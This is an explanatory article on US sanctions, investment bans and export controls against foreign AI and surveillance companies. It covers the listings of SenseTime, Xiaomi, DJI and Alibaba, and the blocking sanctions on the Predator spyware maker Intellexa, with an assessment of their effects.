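# US sanctions on foreign AI and surveillance technology companies

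## What does it mean to put a technology company under sanctions?

Economic sanctions are legal limits on doing business with a foreign country, company or person. Governments impose them to change how the target behaves or to weaken it. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most of them, and for decades its usual targets were hostile governments, their banks, arms dealers and terrorist groups. In recent years the US government has also used sanctions and related trade controls against technology companies, including makers of facial-recognition software, sellers of spyware and hacking tools and, in October 2026, an AI startup in Shanghai.

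When the US government sanctions a foreign technology company, it restricts the Americans who deal with the company, because the company itself is usually outside the reach of American courts. American investors, banks, suppliers and customers must stop some or all of their dealings with it, and they risk fines or prison if they don't. How much this hurts the company depends on how badly it needs those Americans and which dealings the government has forbidden.

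### From emergency to designation

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) underpins the "vast majority" of US sanctions, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* (2026). The president first declares a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president then issues an executive order setting out what conduct can put someone on a list and which dealings then become illegal. Finally, Treasury or the State Department decides that a particular person or company fits the description and publishes the name, a step called designation. Designation requires neither a court's approval nor a criminal conviction. A designated company can petition for removal or sue, but judges tend to defer to the agency.

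Treasury can sanction a company under an executive order signed years earlier. Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13694, on malicious cyber activity from abroad, in April 2015. Treasury used it on February 24, 2026 against Matrix LLC, a Russian company that trades as Operation Zero and deals in exploits, which are ready-made ways of breaking into software. Treasury did not need a new law or a new emergency declaration to do this. Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets* covers the case.

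Helping a designated party is often grounds for designation. The State Department designated Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps in October 2007 under Executive Order 13382, which deals with weapons proliferation. In 2026 the US Treasury designated the company Mustad Limited under the same order for supporting or trying to support the Guards.

Congress can also write the criteria itself, as it did in the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA), which requires the president to sanction foreigners who commit, or profit from, significant theft of US trade secrets. Agencies other than OFAC keep two of the lists that matter most to technology companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps one under export-control law, and the Defense Department keeps the other under Section 1260H of a 2021 defense act.

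### The five lists

| List | Agency | What becomes illegal | Who must comply | An AI or surveillance company on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List | OFAC | Nearly every dealing; banks and others must freeze the company's property | US persons, and others whose deals pass through the United States | Matrix LLC (Operation Zero), hacking tools; designated February 2026 |
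| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies (NS-CMIC) List | OFAC | Buying or selling the company's publicly traded securities, or products built on them | US persons | SenseTime, facial recognition; added December 2021 |
| Menu-Based Sanctions (NS-MBS) List | OFAC | Whatever the individual entry states, from a cap on loans to a freeze | US persons; for some measures only US financial institutions | Shanghai Zhisuan, AI startup; added October 2026 |
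| Entity List | BIS | Sending the company US-controlled goods, software or technology without a license | Anyone, in any country, who handles such items | SenseTime; on the list before December 2021 |
| 1260H List | Defense Department | Pentagon contracts with the company and, from June 2027, Pentagon purchases that include its products | The Pentagon and, in effect, its contractors | CloudWalk, facial recognition; on the June 2026 list |

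"US persons" are American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized under US law along with their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States.

SenseTime appears twice because the lists overlap. According to WilmerHale's *End-of-Year Sanctions Target Chinese Supply Chains and AI, Quantum Computing, and Biotechnology*, Treasury added nine Chinese technology firms to the NS-CMIC List in December 2021, all of which were already on BIS's Entity List.

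The grounds for listing vary widely in seriousness. Treasury accused SenseTime of serious human rights abuse. According to the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), the Defense Department listed CloudWalk for indirect state ownership and affiliation, and for receiving government help that came with the title of "Little Giant", which Beijing gives to promising specialized firms. The department listed Alibaba, the e-commerce group that also develops AI models, for its affiliations with China's industry ministry and with the commission that holds state-owned assets. To qualify for the department's 1260H List, a company must also operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. The department removed ten companies in June 2026 because they did not meet this requirement.

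The 1260H List also has the weakest legal force. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Section 1260H only requires the Pentagon to publish names, whereas an older provision, Section 1237, let the president use emergency economic powers against "Communist Chinese military companies". The NS-CMIC sanctions grew out of Section 1237.

The effect of an NS-MBS listing depends on what the entry says. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, founded Zhisuan in 2023, and a US jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing Google's trade secrets. On October 19, the State Department sanctioned the startup under PAIPA, along with the Beijing incubator MiraclePlus and three entities linked to the incubator. MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). VOA's *US Sanctions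 Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that all five went on the NS-MBS List.

OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists five measures against each of MiraclePlus's two venture funds. OFAC blocked the funds' property and prohibited all transactions with them, except for the importation of goods. It limited loans from US financial institutions to $10 million in any 12 months. Within US jurisdiction, it also banned foreign-exchange deals, bank transfers, and the purchase of "significant amounts" of the funds' equity or debt. The freeze makes most of the other measures redundant. Apart from importing goods, it is hard to see what an American could still do with the funds, although they are on a nominally milder list than the SDN List. However, OFAC issued two general licenses (published permissions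 that anyone may use) the same day, one of which gave business partners time to wind down.

### One company on each list

Redpine AI of Hangzhou, an invented company, trains its models on American chips and sells access to the models over the internet. Its shares trade in Hong Kong. Four American organizations deal with it: a pension fund that owns some of the shares, a chip seller, a bank that handles its dollar payments, and an insurer in Ohio that pays for the software.

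If the Pentagon puts Redpine on the 1260H List, all four may keep dealing with it, though the chip seller must still obey the export rules that cover China as a whole. But since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a contract with a listed company or one under its control. From June 30, 2027, it also may not buy goods or services that include the listed company's own, though WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) notes an exception for components. A defense contractor would therefore hesitate to build Redpine's model into something it hopes to sell to the military.

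Another rule bars Pentagon contracts with companies whose lobbyists also work for a listed firm. Washington's biggest lobbying firms rushed to drop Alibaba and other Chinese clients when the rule took effect, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). Alibaba sued, and a federal judge granted it a preliminary injunction on October 26, 2026 (Baptista and Chen, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, 2026). The injunction covers the contract restrictions but does not affect Alibaba's listing.

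Now suppose BIS adds Redpine to the Entity List. The chip seller needs a license for every shipment of US-controlled items, and BIS normally presumes it will refuse. BIS can set looser terms, as it did when it listed the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in 2020 and applied that presumption only to items "uniquely required" for making advanced chips. The pension fund can keep its shares, and the bank can keep processing payments as long as it does not knowingly finance an illegal shipment. The insurer can keep using the software because the rule covers only what goes to Redpine, but its engineers would need a license to send controlled source code to Hangzhou to fix a problem.

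The NS-CMIC List has the opposite effect. The pension fund has to stop trading Redpine's shares, and it cannot avoid the ban by trading derivatives or securities designed to track them. The other three are unaffected. The ban would also have very little effect if Redpine were still a private startup, because it covers only publicly traded securities. Separate US rules on outbound investment may apply to a private stake.

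The effect of being on the NS-MBS List depends on which measures OFAC specifies in the entry. If OFAC imposed only the loan cap, only the bank would be affected, and only above $10 million. If OFAC imposed the MiraclePlus measures, the fund, the chip seller and the bank would all have to stop their transactions. The insurer might cite the exception for imported goods, but it fits an online subscription poorly.

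Finally, putting Redpine on the SDN List imposes blocking sanctions, and all four must stop dealing with it unless OFAC gives permission. The bank must freeze any Redpine money it holds, the fund cannot sell its Redpine shares, and the chip seller cannot collect on an unpaid invoice. The same rules apply to any company in which Redpine owns half or more.

The mildest and most severe of these measures are clear, but the order of those in between depends on the company. Redpine would probably give up its American shareholders sooner than its American chips. A rival that trained on Chinese chips and was about to sell shares to New York funds would rather lose access to American chips than to American investors.

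### Primary sanctions, secondary sanctions and export controls

The OFAC restrictions on these four Americans are primary sanctions. They apply to US persons and to foreigners whose transactions pass through the United States. Dollar payments between foreign companies are often covered because they commonly run through American banks. But primary sanctions generally do not apply if, for example, a bank in Dubai keeps a yuan account for Redpine and no American or dollar is involved.

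Under secondary sanctions, the US government threatens to penalize people and companies outside the US, such as a bank in Dubai, for dealing with a sanctioned company. Gibson Dunn explains that a foreign bank can lose access to the US financial system or have all its property within US reach frozen. In practice, the bank has to choose between keeping the sanctioned customer and keeping its access to dollars. Foreign banks that handle transactions for Russia's military industry already face this threat. The "secondary tariffs" of 2025 work differently. When President Trump wanted India to stop buying Russian oil, he raised duties on Indian goods rather than penalizing particular companies.

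Export controls, which include the Entity List, are a separate body of law from sanctions. Sanctions apply to people and companies, so an American may not sell even office chairs to a company on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, while export controls apply to items, even after they leave the United States. The Entity List rule covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a single country. A reseller in Malaysia who passes a US-made AI chip to a company on the Entity List without a license therefore breaks American law, even if no American took part. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also restrict an item for a whole country without listing anyone.

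News reports tend to call all of this "blacklisting". Both headlines about Alibaba's court case used the word, as did Liu (2026), in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, for a list that does not in itself stop a US pension fund from buying shares in the companies on it. Gibson Dunn's lawyers use the same word for the full freeze imposed on the Russian oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025. The two measures can be connected, and Chinese companies fear that the Pentagon's list will lead to something worse. They have some reason to, because a recent law requires the president to report within two years on whether any company on the 1260H List also qualifies for the NS-CMIC List. Being added to the NS-CMIC List would be far more serious for Alibaba and Baidu, whose securities trade in the United States, than losing Pentagon contracts.

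### Some terms from AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American ones. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Most American frontier developers keep this file private and sell access to the model over the internet, as Redpine does. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download it and run the model on their own machines. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot release many of their models this way. Once users have downloaded an open-weight model, they don't need an account with the developer and never have to pay it.

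Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains the other model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models without permission.

In US government documents, "super intelligence" can now mean ordinary AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with this term in government language, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Agencies must use it in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the term has the same legal definition that US law already gave AI. Elsewhere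 the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and some federal agencies still say AI, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). When the State Department wrote in October that Ding had claimed his startup could replicate Google's "super intelligence infrastructure technology", it meant the computing systems on which Google trains and runs ordinary AI models.

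## What did the US investment ban do to SenseTime and other listed companies?

President Trump (2020), in *Executive Order 13959*, declared a national emergency on November 12 over American money that was reaching China's armed forces. He argued that Beijing compels nominally private companies to support the military, a policy known as military-civil fusion, and that those companies then raise capital from Americans, partly by getting their shares into index funds. From January 11, 2021, the order barred Americans from buying the publicly traded securities of 31 Chinese companies, including the telecoms group Huawei, the camera maker Hikvision and the computer maker Sugon.

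The Pentagon chose the companies covered by the ban. Section 1237 of a 1998 law required it to list "Communist Chinese military companies", but it published no list until June 2020. By January 14, 2021, it had named 44 companies, according to the Federalist Society's *Injunctions Highlight Challenge Targeting China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*. The last batch included Xiaomi, the world's third-largest smartphone maker, and Luokung, a software company, both of which sued.

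### Why Xiaomi and Luokung won

Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard both cases. On March 12, 2021, three days before the ban on Xiaomi's shares was due to begin, he suspended it and gave his reasons in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021).

The Pentagon had justified the listing in a two-page memo that misquoted the law. The memo cited Xiaomi's plans to invest in 5G and AI, which modern armies also use, and a state award that named its chief executive, Lei Jun, an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". Contreras found neither reason convincing. Phone makers have to invest in 5G and AI to stay in business, and if that justified a listing, the Pentagon could list any Chinese company whose technology has a military use. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the head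 of an infant formula company and the maker of a well-known chili sauce.

The case also depended on the meaning of "affiliated". Nobody claimed that the Chinese army or a ministry owned or controlled Xiaomi, so the Pentagon had to show that the company was affiliated with one of them. Its lawyers argued that a "common purpose" was enough. Contreras read the word more narrowly, as effective control or common ownership, and under that definition the law did not cover Xiaomi. The lawyers also conceded that they could not identify any technology that Xiaomi had transferred to the Chinese state.

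Contreras applied the same test in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. Dept. of Defense* (2021) on May 5. The Pentagon had five pieces of evidence this time, about Luokung's technologies and its state-linked partners, but lost again. Contreras wrote that the Pentagon's definition of affiliation "would have almost no limiting principle", as quoted in the law firm Wiley's *U.S. Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List* (2021). Both rulings were preliminary, but the government agreed on May 11 to take Xiaomi off the list without waiting for a final ruling in its case.

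### The rewritten ban

*Executive Order 14032* (Biden, 2021) replaced the core of Trump's order on June 3. Treasury now decides which companies to list, after consulting the State Department and, if it chooses, the Pentagon. The order drops the old test of affiliation and lets Treasury list any company that operates, or has ever operated, in China's defense or surveillance technology sector. Treasury can also list a company that owns or controls such a business, or is owned or controlled by one.

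This made listings much easier to defend. Under the old rule, the government had to prove a tie to the Chinese army or a ministry, and such ties are often hidden. Now Treasury may need little more than a company's product catalog to show that the company works in surveillance technology. Treasury still has to give reasons backed by evidence, so a memo as weak as the one on Xiaomi would have failed under the new order too.

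Biden also widened the emergency to cover Chinese surveillance technology used abroad, or used for repression anywhere. This made human rights abuse a reason for a ban that had originally been about weapons. The order listed 59 companies, according to Thompson Hine's *Biden Administration Expands Chinese Military Industrial Company Sanctions* (2021). Huawei and Hikvision were still on the list, but Xiaomi, Luokung and, for the moment, Sugon were not. Luokung dropped its lawsuit within two weeks because Americans could buy its shares again, according to Law360's *Luokung Technology Corp. et al v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (2021).

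### What Americans may not do

Biden's order forbids Americans to buy or sell listed companies' securities, or derivatives of them, in any currency and on any exchange in the world. The ban also covers index funds that hold the shares.

The ban begins 60 days after the US government lists a company. Americans then have until one year after the listing to make trades, but only to dispose of what they own.

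| Companies | Listed | Ban begins | Divestment window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 59 companies in Biden's order | June 3, 2021 | August 2, 2021 | June 3, 2022 |
| SenseTime | December 10, 2021 | February 8, 2022 | December 10, 2022 |
| Megvii, CloudWalk, DJI and five others | December 16, 2021 | February 14, 2022 | December 16, 2022 |

The first version of Trump's order restricted only purchases, but a January 2021 amendment required Americans to sell all their existing shares within a year. Biden's order doesn't require them to sell. *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) explains that investors who miss the deadline may keep their old shares indefinitely but cannot sell them without government permission. Some lawyers gave stricter advice at the time. Thompson Hine told clients in December 2021 that they "must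 divest", which is prudent but goes further than the text of the order.

Other business with a listed company, including working for it, stays legal, and foreigners can still buy its shares. The ban applies only to the companies that Treasury names and does not automatically extend to their subsidiaries or parents, which mattered a good deal for SenseTime.

### SenseTime's offering

In December 2021 SenseTime was a week away from going public in Hong Kong, with trading due to start on December 17. It planned to sell 1.5 billion shares at HK$3.85 to HK$3.99 each, according to *SenseTime to Delay Hong Kong IPO Over U.S. Blacklisting* (Li, 2021). At the top price, the sale would have raised $767 million.

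Treasury listed SenseTime on December 10, which surprised the company and its bankers. In its *Company Statement* (2021), SenseTime called the accusations "unfounded" and said it regretted being "caught in the middle of geopolitical tension". SenseTime postponed the offering, and WilmerHale gave the new date as December 30.

Li reported that American investors would be excluded from the share sale. OFAC (2021) had named SenseTime Group Limited, a Hong Kong company, for owning or controlling a business in surveillance technology. It had not named the parent company that was selling the shares, SenseTime Group Inc. of the Cayman Islands. Even for the Hong Kong company, the ban would not begin until February. American funds could probably have taken part legally, but SenseTime excluded them, presumably because Treasury could have added the parent at any time and left them holding shares they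 could not sell.

The offering went ahead on the new date without them. SenseTime sold the same number of shares at HK$3.85, the bottom of the price range, and raised about $740 million. Cornerstone investors, who commit to buying before an offering opens, bought well over half of the shares. Several of these investors were Chinese state-backed funds.

If SenseTime had priced its shares at the top of its range, it would have raised only about $27 million more, or less than 4 percent. American demand could not have pushed the price above the range SenseTime had already set, so the investment ban cost it roughly that much at most in immediate proceeds. The range itself may have been lower because BIS had put SenseTime on the Entity List in 2019.

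SenseTime's revenue fell from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.4 billion in 2023, then recovered to about 3.8 billion in 2024, and the company lost money every year from 2021 to 2024. It sold more new shares in Hong Kong in 2024 and 2025, at less than half the 2021 price. Much of this is hard to attribute to the investment ban, because SenseTime also faced export controls and was moving from surveillance software to generative AI, which is expensive to build.

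### The eight firms of December 16

Six days after adding SenseTime to the investment ban list, Treasury added eight more companies, which it accused of helping to track minorities in China, particularly the Uyghurs. They were the facial-recognition firms Megvii, CloudWalk and Yitu, the drone maker DJI, Sugon, and the smaller surveillance and data companies Leon Technology, NetPosa and Meiya Pico. Sugon had been removed from the list six months earlier.

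*OFAC updates its lists* (BankersOnline, 2021) reproduces the official entries, which give stock tickers for only four of the eight companies: Sugon, Leon, NetPosa and Meiya Pico. The other four, Megvii, CloudWalk, Yitu and DJI, are the best known of the group, but they had no public shares to ban. For them, the listing served as a warning about any future share sale. CloudWalk went public in Shanghai the following May anyway. DJI has stayed private and has not needed American shareholders to dominate its industry. In February 2025, more than three years after the listing, expert testimony to a congressional commission put DJI's share of the world's consumer drone market at 90 percent.

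### Does the ban raise the cost of capital?

Judging by SenseTime and DJI, the ban looks symbolic. It might be, because most share trading moves existing shares from one investor to another. When an American fund sells its Hikvision shares to a buyer in Shanghai, Hikvision neither gains nor loses cash. The ban costs a company money if it lowers the share price and the company then needs to issue new shares or pays its staff in stock.

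Xiaomi's case offers stronger evidence of harm. The company had to prove harm in court, so there is a record of how being put on the Pentagon's blacklist affected it before the ban began. In the month after the Pentagon's announcement, Xiaomi's shares fell 9.5 percent, reducing its market value by about $10 billion, while its peers' shares rose. After a fall of that size, a company has to issue about 10.5 percent more shares to raise the same amount. Xiaomi had obtained a third of its 2020 financing from US capital markets and expected to have to replace about $1.5 billion in 2021.

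The damage also spread beyond American investors. FTSE Russell, an index company in the London Stock Exchange's group, decided to drop Xiaomi from its global and Chinese indexes, which forces funds that track those indexes to sell the shares. Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs planned to suspend trading in warrants tied to Xiaomi's Hong Kong shares. A large European customer backed out of a partnership, and a senior finance executive resigned because of how the ban would affect his stock-based pay. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that Xiaomi could raise money from non-Americans instead. Contreras was not persuaded, because the world's capital markets are so closely connected.

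These numbers need some caution because they come from Lin Bin, a Xiaomi co-founder and plaintiff who had every reason to stress the harm. A one-month comparison with peers is also a crude measure. It cannot separate the effect of the ban from the damage to Xiaomi's reputation after the Pentagon called it a Communist Chinese military company.

Even so, I think the ban had a real effect on a company like Xiaomi, with widely held shares, a place in the main indexes and a regular need for outside money. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom also lost their New York listings because of the ban, after the New York Stock Exchange moved to delist them in May 2021. SenseTime, by contrast, had no American public shareholders to lose, and state-backed funds were ready to buy its shares.

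### The list since 2021

Treasury has made little use of the ban since that December, when the nine additions brought the list to 68 names. The president has to renew the underlying emergency every year, and did so in November 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). In February 2026, seven members of Congress asked Treasury to look at companies that other agencies had blacklisted, some of them years before. Their letter, published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), named the AI developer Zhipu, the internet group Tencent, the AI chip designers Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads, and the memory-chip maker CXMT, which was planning to raise $4 billion in Shanghai. It also named DJI, although Treasury had already listed it in 2021.

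The lawmakers were relying on the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the 2026 defense act, which requires the president to report on whether companies on the 1260H List qualify for the investment ban. The report is due every two years, according to Cleary's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026), but the president does not have to ban anything.

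Still, the reports give investors a reason to watch the 1260H List. On February 13, 2026, the Pentagon posted an update that added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, then withdrew it within minutes without explanation. The companies' shares swung in the meantime, according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026). A nearly identical list appeared in June. DLA Piper found one notable difference, which was that the June list included the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, which the February version had dropped. The June update added 65 names, 48 of them subsidiaries, bringing the total to 188, according to Tang's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026).

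Since January 2026, Pentagon contractors have needed a waiver to use AI products from companies on the 1260H List in their work for the department, as Kobes and colleagues point out. The list includes Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's major AI developers.

Companies are also fighting these listings in court, with mixed results. DJI lost most of its appeal on August 14, 2026. The Pentagon had listed it partly because a Chinese planning agency had recognized it as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", a status that brings subsidies and tax breaks. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Circuit Judge Garcia (2026) accepted this status as evidence of state assistance. Xiaomi had won a 2021 case involving an honor given to far fewer companies. But DJI was listed under Section 1260H, which, unlike the older law applied to Xiaomi, covers companies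 that knowingly receive certain kinds of government help.

The Pentagon still has to explain how DJI contributes to China's defense industry, however. It had blacked out its entire explanation, and the lower court had substituted its own reasoning, so Garcia sent that part of the case back. In November the Pentagon removed the drug-services company WuXi AppTec under a court order. The judge found that officials had confused the share of a fund's portfolio invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi that the fund owned, according to *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026) on the blog Bureaucracy Times.

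Being on the 1260H List is not in itself grounds for banning investment in a company. The Pentagon listed Alibaba for its government affiliations, which are not grounds for a ban under Biden's order. Treasury would have to find that Alibaba, or a company it controls, has worked in defense or surveillance technology. For a group of Alibaba's size, a single subsidiary that sells surveillance systems to the police might be enough.

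## How do blocking sanctions work, and what have they done to surveillance vendors?

Blocking sanctions go much further than the investment ban on SenseTime and DJI. The US government has never used them against Hikvision but has used them against several smaller surveillance and hacking companies. The best-documented case is Intellexa, a group of mostly European companies that sells the phone spyware Predator to governments. Predator's operator can read the messages on an infected phone, track its location and switch on its microphone.

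### From listing to removal

OFAC added Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, associate Sara Hamou, and five companies to the SDN List on March 5, 2024. According to Axios' *Treasury sanctions Intellexa spyware consortium in unprecedented move* (2024), a senior official told reporters that Treasury had never sanctioned a spyware organization before. Unlike the investment ban, a block applies immediately, so the target has no time to move its money.

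According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024), Americans who held any property of the seven sanctioned members had to freeze it and report it to OFAC. Property includes bank balances, shares and money owed under a contract. The owner keeps legal title to frozen property, but nobody may sell, move or spend it without OFAC's permission.

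Americans also may not provide funds, goods or services to a blocked person, or receive any from one. "Services" covers much of what a software company needs day to day. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) reports, based on leaked files, that Intellexa relied on Microsoft Teams for internal communication into 2024, until shortly before the block. From March 5, Microsoft could not legally sell Teams to Intellexa.

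The ban extends to payments between foreigners if the money passes through the United States. Suppose a ministry in Central Asia pays an Intellexa company in Ireland in dollars through a bank in New York, whose software checks the names against the SDN List. If the software finds a match, the bank has to hold the money in a blocked account rather than return it, so the ministry loses its money and Intellexa isn't paid.

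OFAC can ease a block by issuing general licenses, usually to protect the target's business partners. When it imposed Cuba-related sanctions in July 2026, it issued one license for winding down dealings with the investment company CEIBA and another for certain trades in CEIBA's shares and debt (OFAC, *Counter Terrorism Designations; Counter Narcotics Designations; Cuba Designations; Belarus-related Designation Removal*, 2026). These licenses often come with conditions. In 2023, OFAC gave people about three months to wind down dealings with East-West United Bank, but any payment to a blocked person had to go into a blocked account. Anyone whose deal isn't covered by a general license can apply for a specific license.

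An American who breaks the rules by accident can still face a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of more than $370,000, whichever is higher. Deliberate violations can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. OFAC also pursues individuals, and Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* ranks a December 2025 penalty as the third-largest civil fine ever imposed on an individual. The law firm also cites a case from that month which showed that a lawyer's approval of a deal is only a limited defense.

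A block has no end date, but the target can petition OFAC for removal by arguing that the evidence was wrong or that circumstances have changed. To show changed circumstances, targets often resign from a post or sell a stake, as the main owner of the Russian aluminum company Rusal did to get the company off the list in 2019.

### Why banks and suppliers leave early

Treasury sanctioned Hamou partly because she had rented office space in Greece for an Intellexa company. A Greek landlord who took that rent in euros and the Greek bank that handled the payment would not normally have broken American law, but both would have had good reasons to stop.

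Treasury warned in the March announcement that banks and others who deal with the seven might face sanctions themselves. For a bank in Athens, the modest fees from an account like Intellexa's are not worth that risk. The bank also can't safely work out how much business it can keep, because Dilian controlled a network of companies in several countries, some only partly, and the 50 percent rule can block companies that OFAC has never named. Closing every account that looks connected costs less than paying lawyers to determine which ones are blocked.

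A supplier makes a similar calculation, since it may have American customers or lenders, and its bank may start asking about the payments. This caution can cut a blocked company off from people whom US law doesn't bind, but only if they know who they are dealing with, so the company has a strong reason to trade under another name.

### The case against Intellexa

Treasury sanctioned Intellexa, the maker of Predator spyware, under Executive Order 13694, a 2015 cyber order that was not written with commercial spyware in mind. The order covers hacking from abroad that poses a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy. The hacking must also have the purpose or effect of misappropriating things like trade secrets or "personal identifiers" for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Spying on dissidents does not by itself meet these criteria, so Treasury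 stressed that Predator's operators had targeted American officials, journalists and policy experts. The Biden administration said more than 50 US government staff had been targeted, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*.

Four of the five companies had already been on the Entity List since July 2023. The block also covered the fifth, Thalestris Limited of Ireland, which held the distribution rights to Predator and served as the group's financial holding company.

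On September 16, 2024, OFAC blocked five more people, including the executives Merom Harpaz and Felix Bitzios and the financier Andrea Gambazzi. It also blocked Aliada Group, a British Virgin Islands company, for enabling Intellexa's transactions, according to SecureWorld (2024). US officials said at the time that Intellexa had kept selling spyware after the March sanctions.

### What happened to Predator

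No outsider has published Intellexa's accounts for the period since the block, so the evidence comes mostly from its customers' servers. Predator sends stolen data back to the customer through a chain of rented machines, and researchers can follow some of the traffic. Recorded Future, an American company that sells research on hackers, has tracked this traffic since before the block.

Predator seemed largely inactive after the March sanctions, but by September 2024 at least four groups of servers were running, with an extra layer to hide the customers, according to Recorded Future's *Predator Spyware Infrastructure Returns Following Exposure and Sanctions* (2024). In June 2025, Recorded Future's *Predator Still Active, with New Client and Corporate Links Identified* (2025) described a significant decline and then a resurgence. Its researcher Julian-Ferdinand Vögele updated that report in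 December 2025 with *Intellexa’s Global Corporate Web* (2025). The table combines the last two reports.

| Suspected customer | Activity after the March 2024 block |
|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Stopped in September 2024 |
| Angola | Stopped around September 2024, resumed in early 2025, still active late that year |
| Mozambique | Began in the first half of 2024, active until at least June 2025 |
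| Egypt, Trinidad and Tobago, Botswana | Went silent in March, May and June 2025, respectively |
| Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan, Mongolia | Still active in late 2025 |
| Iraq | Probably still active in 2025 |

Some of these governments may have stopped using Predator, but it is hard to attribute this to the sanctions. The Congolese operator stopped about two weeks after Recorded Future wrote about it, which suggests that exposure mattered more. The strongest case for an effect of sanctions is a small group of servers, possibly run from Eastern Europe, that became inactive in November 2024, two months after the second round. But Recorded Future thinks those servers may have been used only to test the system.

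Vögele found fewer Predator servers in 2025 than in 2024 and concluded that activity had probably slowed. But Intellexa had also become better at hiding, giving its web domains less revealing names and placing more of its servers behind Cloudflare, an American company whose protection against attacks also hides where websites are hosted.

Google's researchers were much more pessimistic, writing in December 2025 that Intellexa was "evading restrictions and thriving" (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator*, 2025). They linked the company to at least 15 of the 70 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that Google had documented since 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*.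 This figure shows that Intellexa had access to expensive tools, but not that it grew under sanctions, because much of that period came before the block. Amnesty International also identified a new attempted attack on a lawyer in Pakistan in the summer of 2025.

Intellexa's sales channels also seem to have survived. Vögele identified four companies that probably belong to its network and whose websites all went live between March 8 and 26, 2024, within three weeks of the block. At least one of them, Pulse FZCO of Dubai, was in business before the sanctions, though the timing of the websites looks like a response to them. In October 2023, Pulse shipped about $12.4 million worth of equipment to a company in Kazakhstan and made a delivery to Botswana's intelligence agency. Predator activity in Botswana began about a month later. Intellexa therefore probably had a way to export through Dubai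 before Treasury acted, though after the Entity List had made four of its companies harder to supply.

All four websites were hosted on a server belonging to the same American company, and three were still there in late 2025. If blocked persons own at least half of each of these companies, the host should have cut them off, but it would have had no obvious reason to suspect an advertising agency or a data consultancy.

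The sanctions may still have hurt Intellexa. Vögele argues that they make technology and technical support harder to obtain, and may push staff toward personal devices and informal suppliers, which are less secure. This is plausible, but nobody has measured these effects.

### Three people come off the list

On December 30, 2025, OFAC removed Hamou, Harpaz and Gambazzi from the SDN List without giving a reason. A US official then told CyberScoop that the three had petitioned for reconsideration and had each "demonstrated measures to separate themselves" from Intellexa (*Treasury removes Intellexa spyware-linked trio from sanctions list*). All six companies and four people, including Dilian, remained blocked.

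If the official was right, the removals are the clearest success of the sanctions, because a manager, a financier and a specialist in offshore companies left a business that needed them. But Treasury published no evidence that they had left. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now said the public deserved to see the evidence. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, worried that other vendors would conclude that lobbying could get them off the list.

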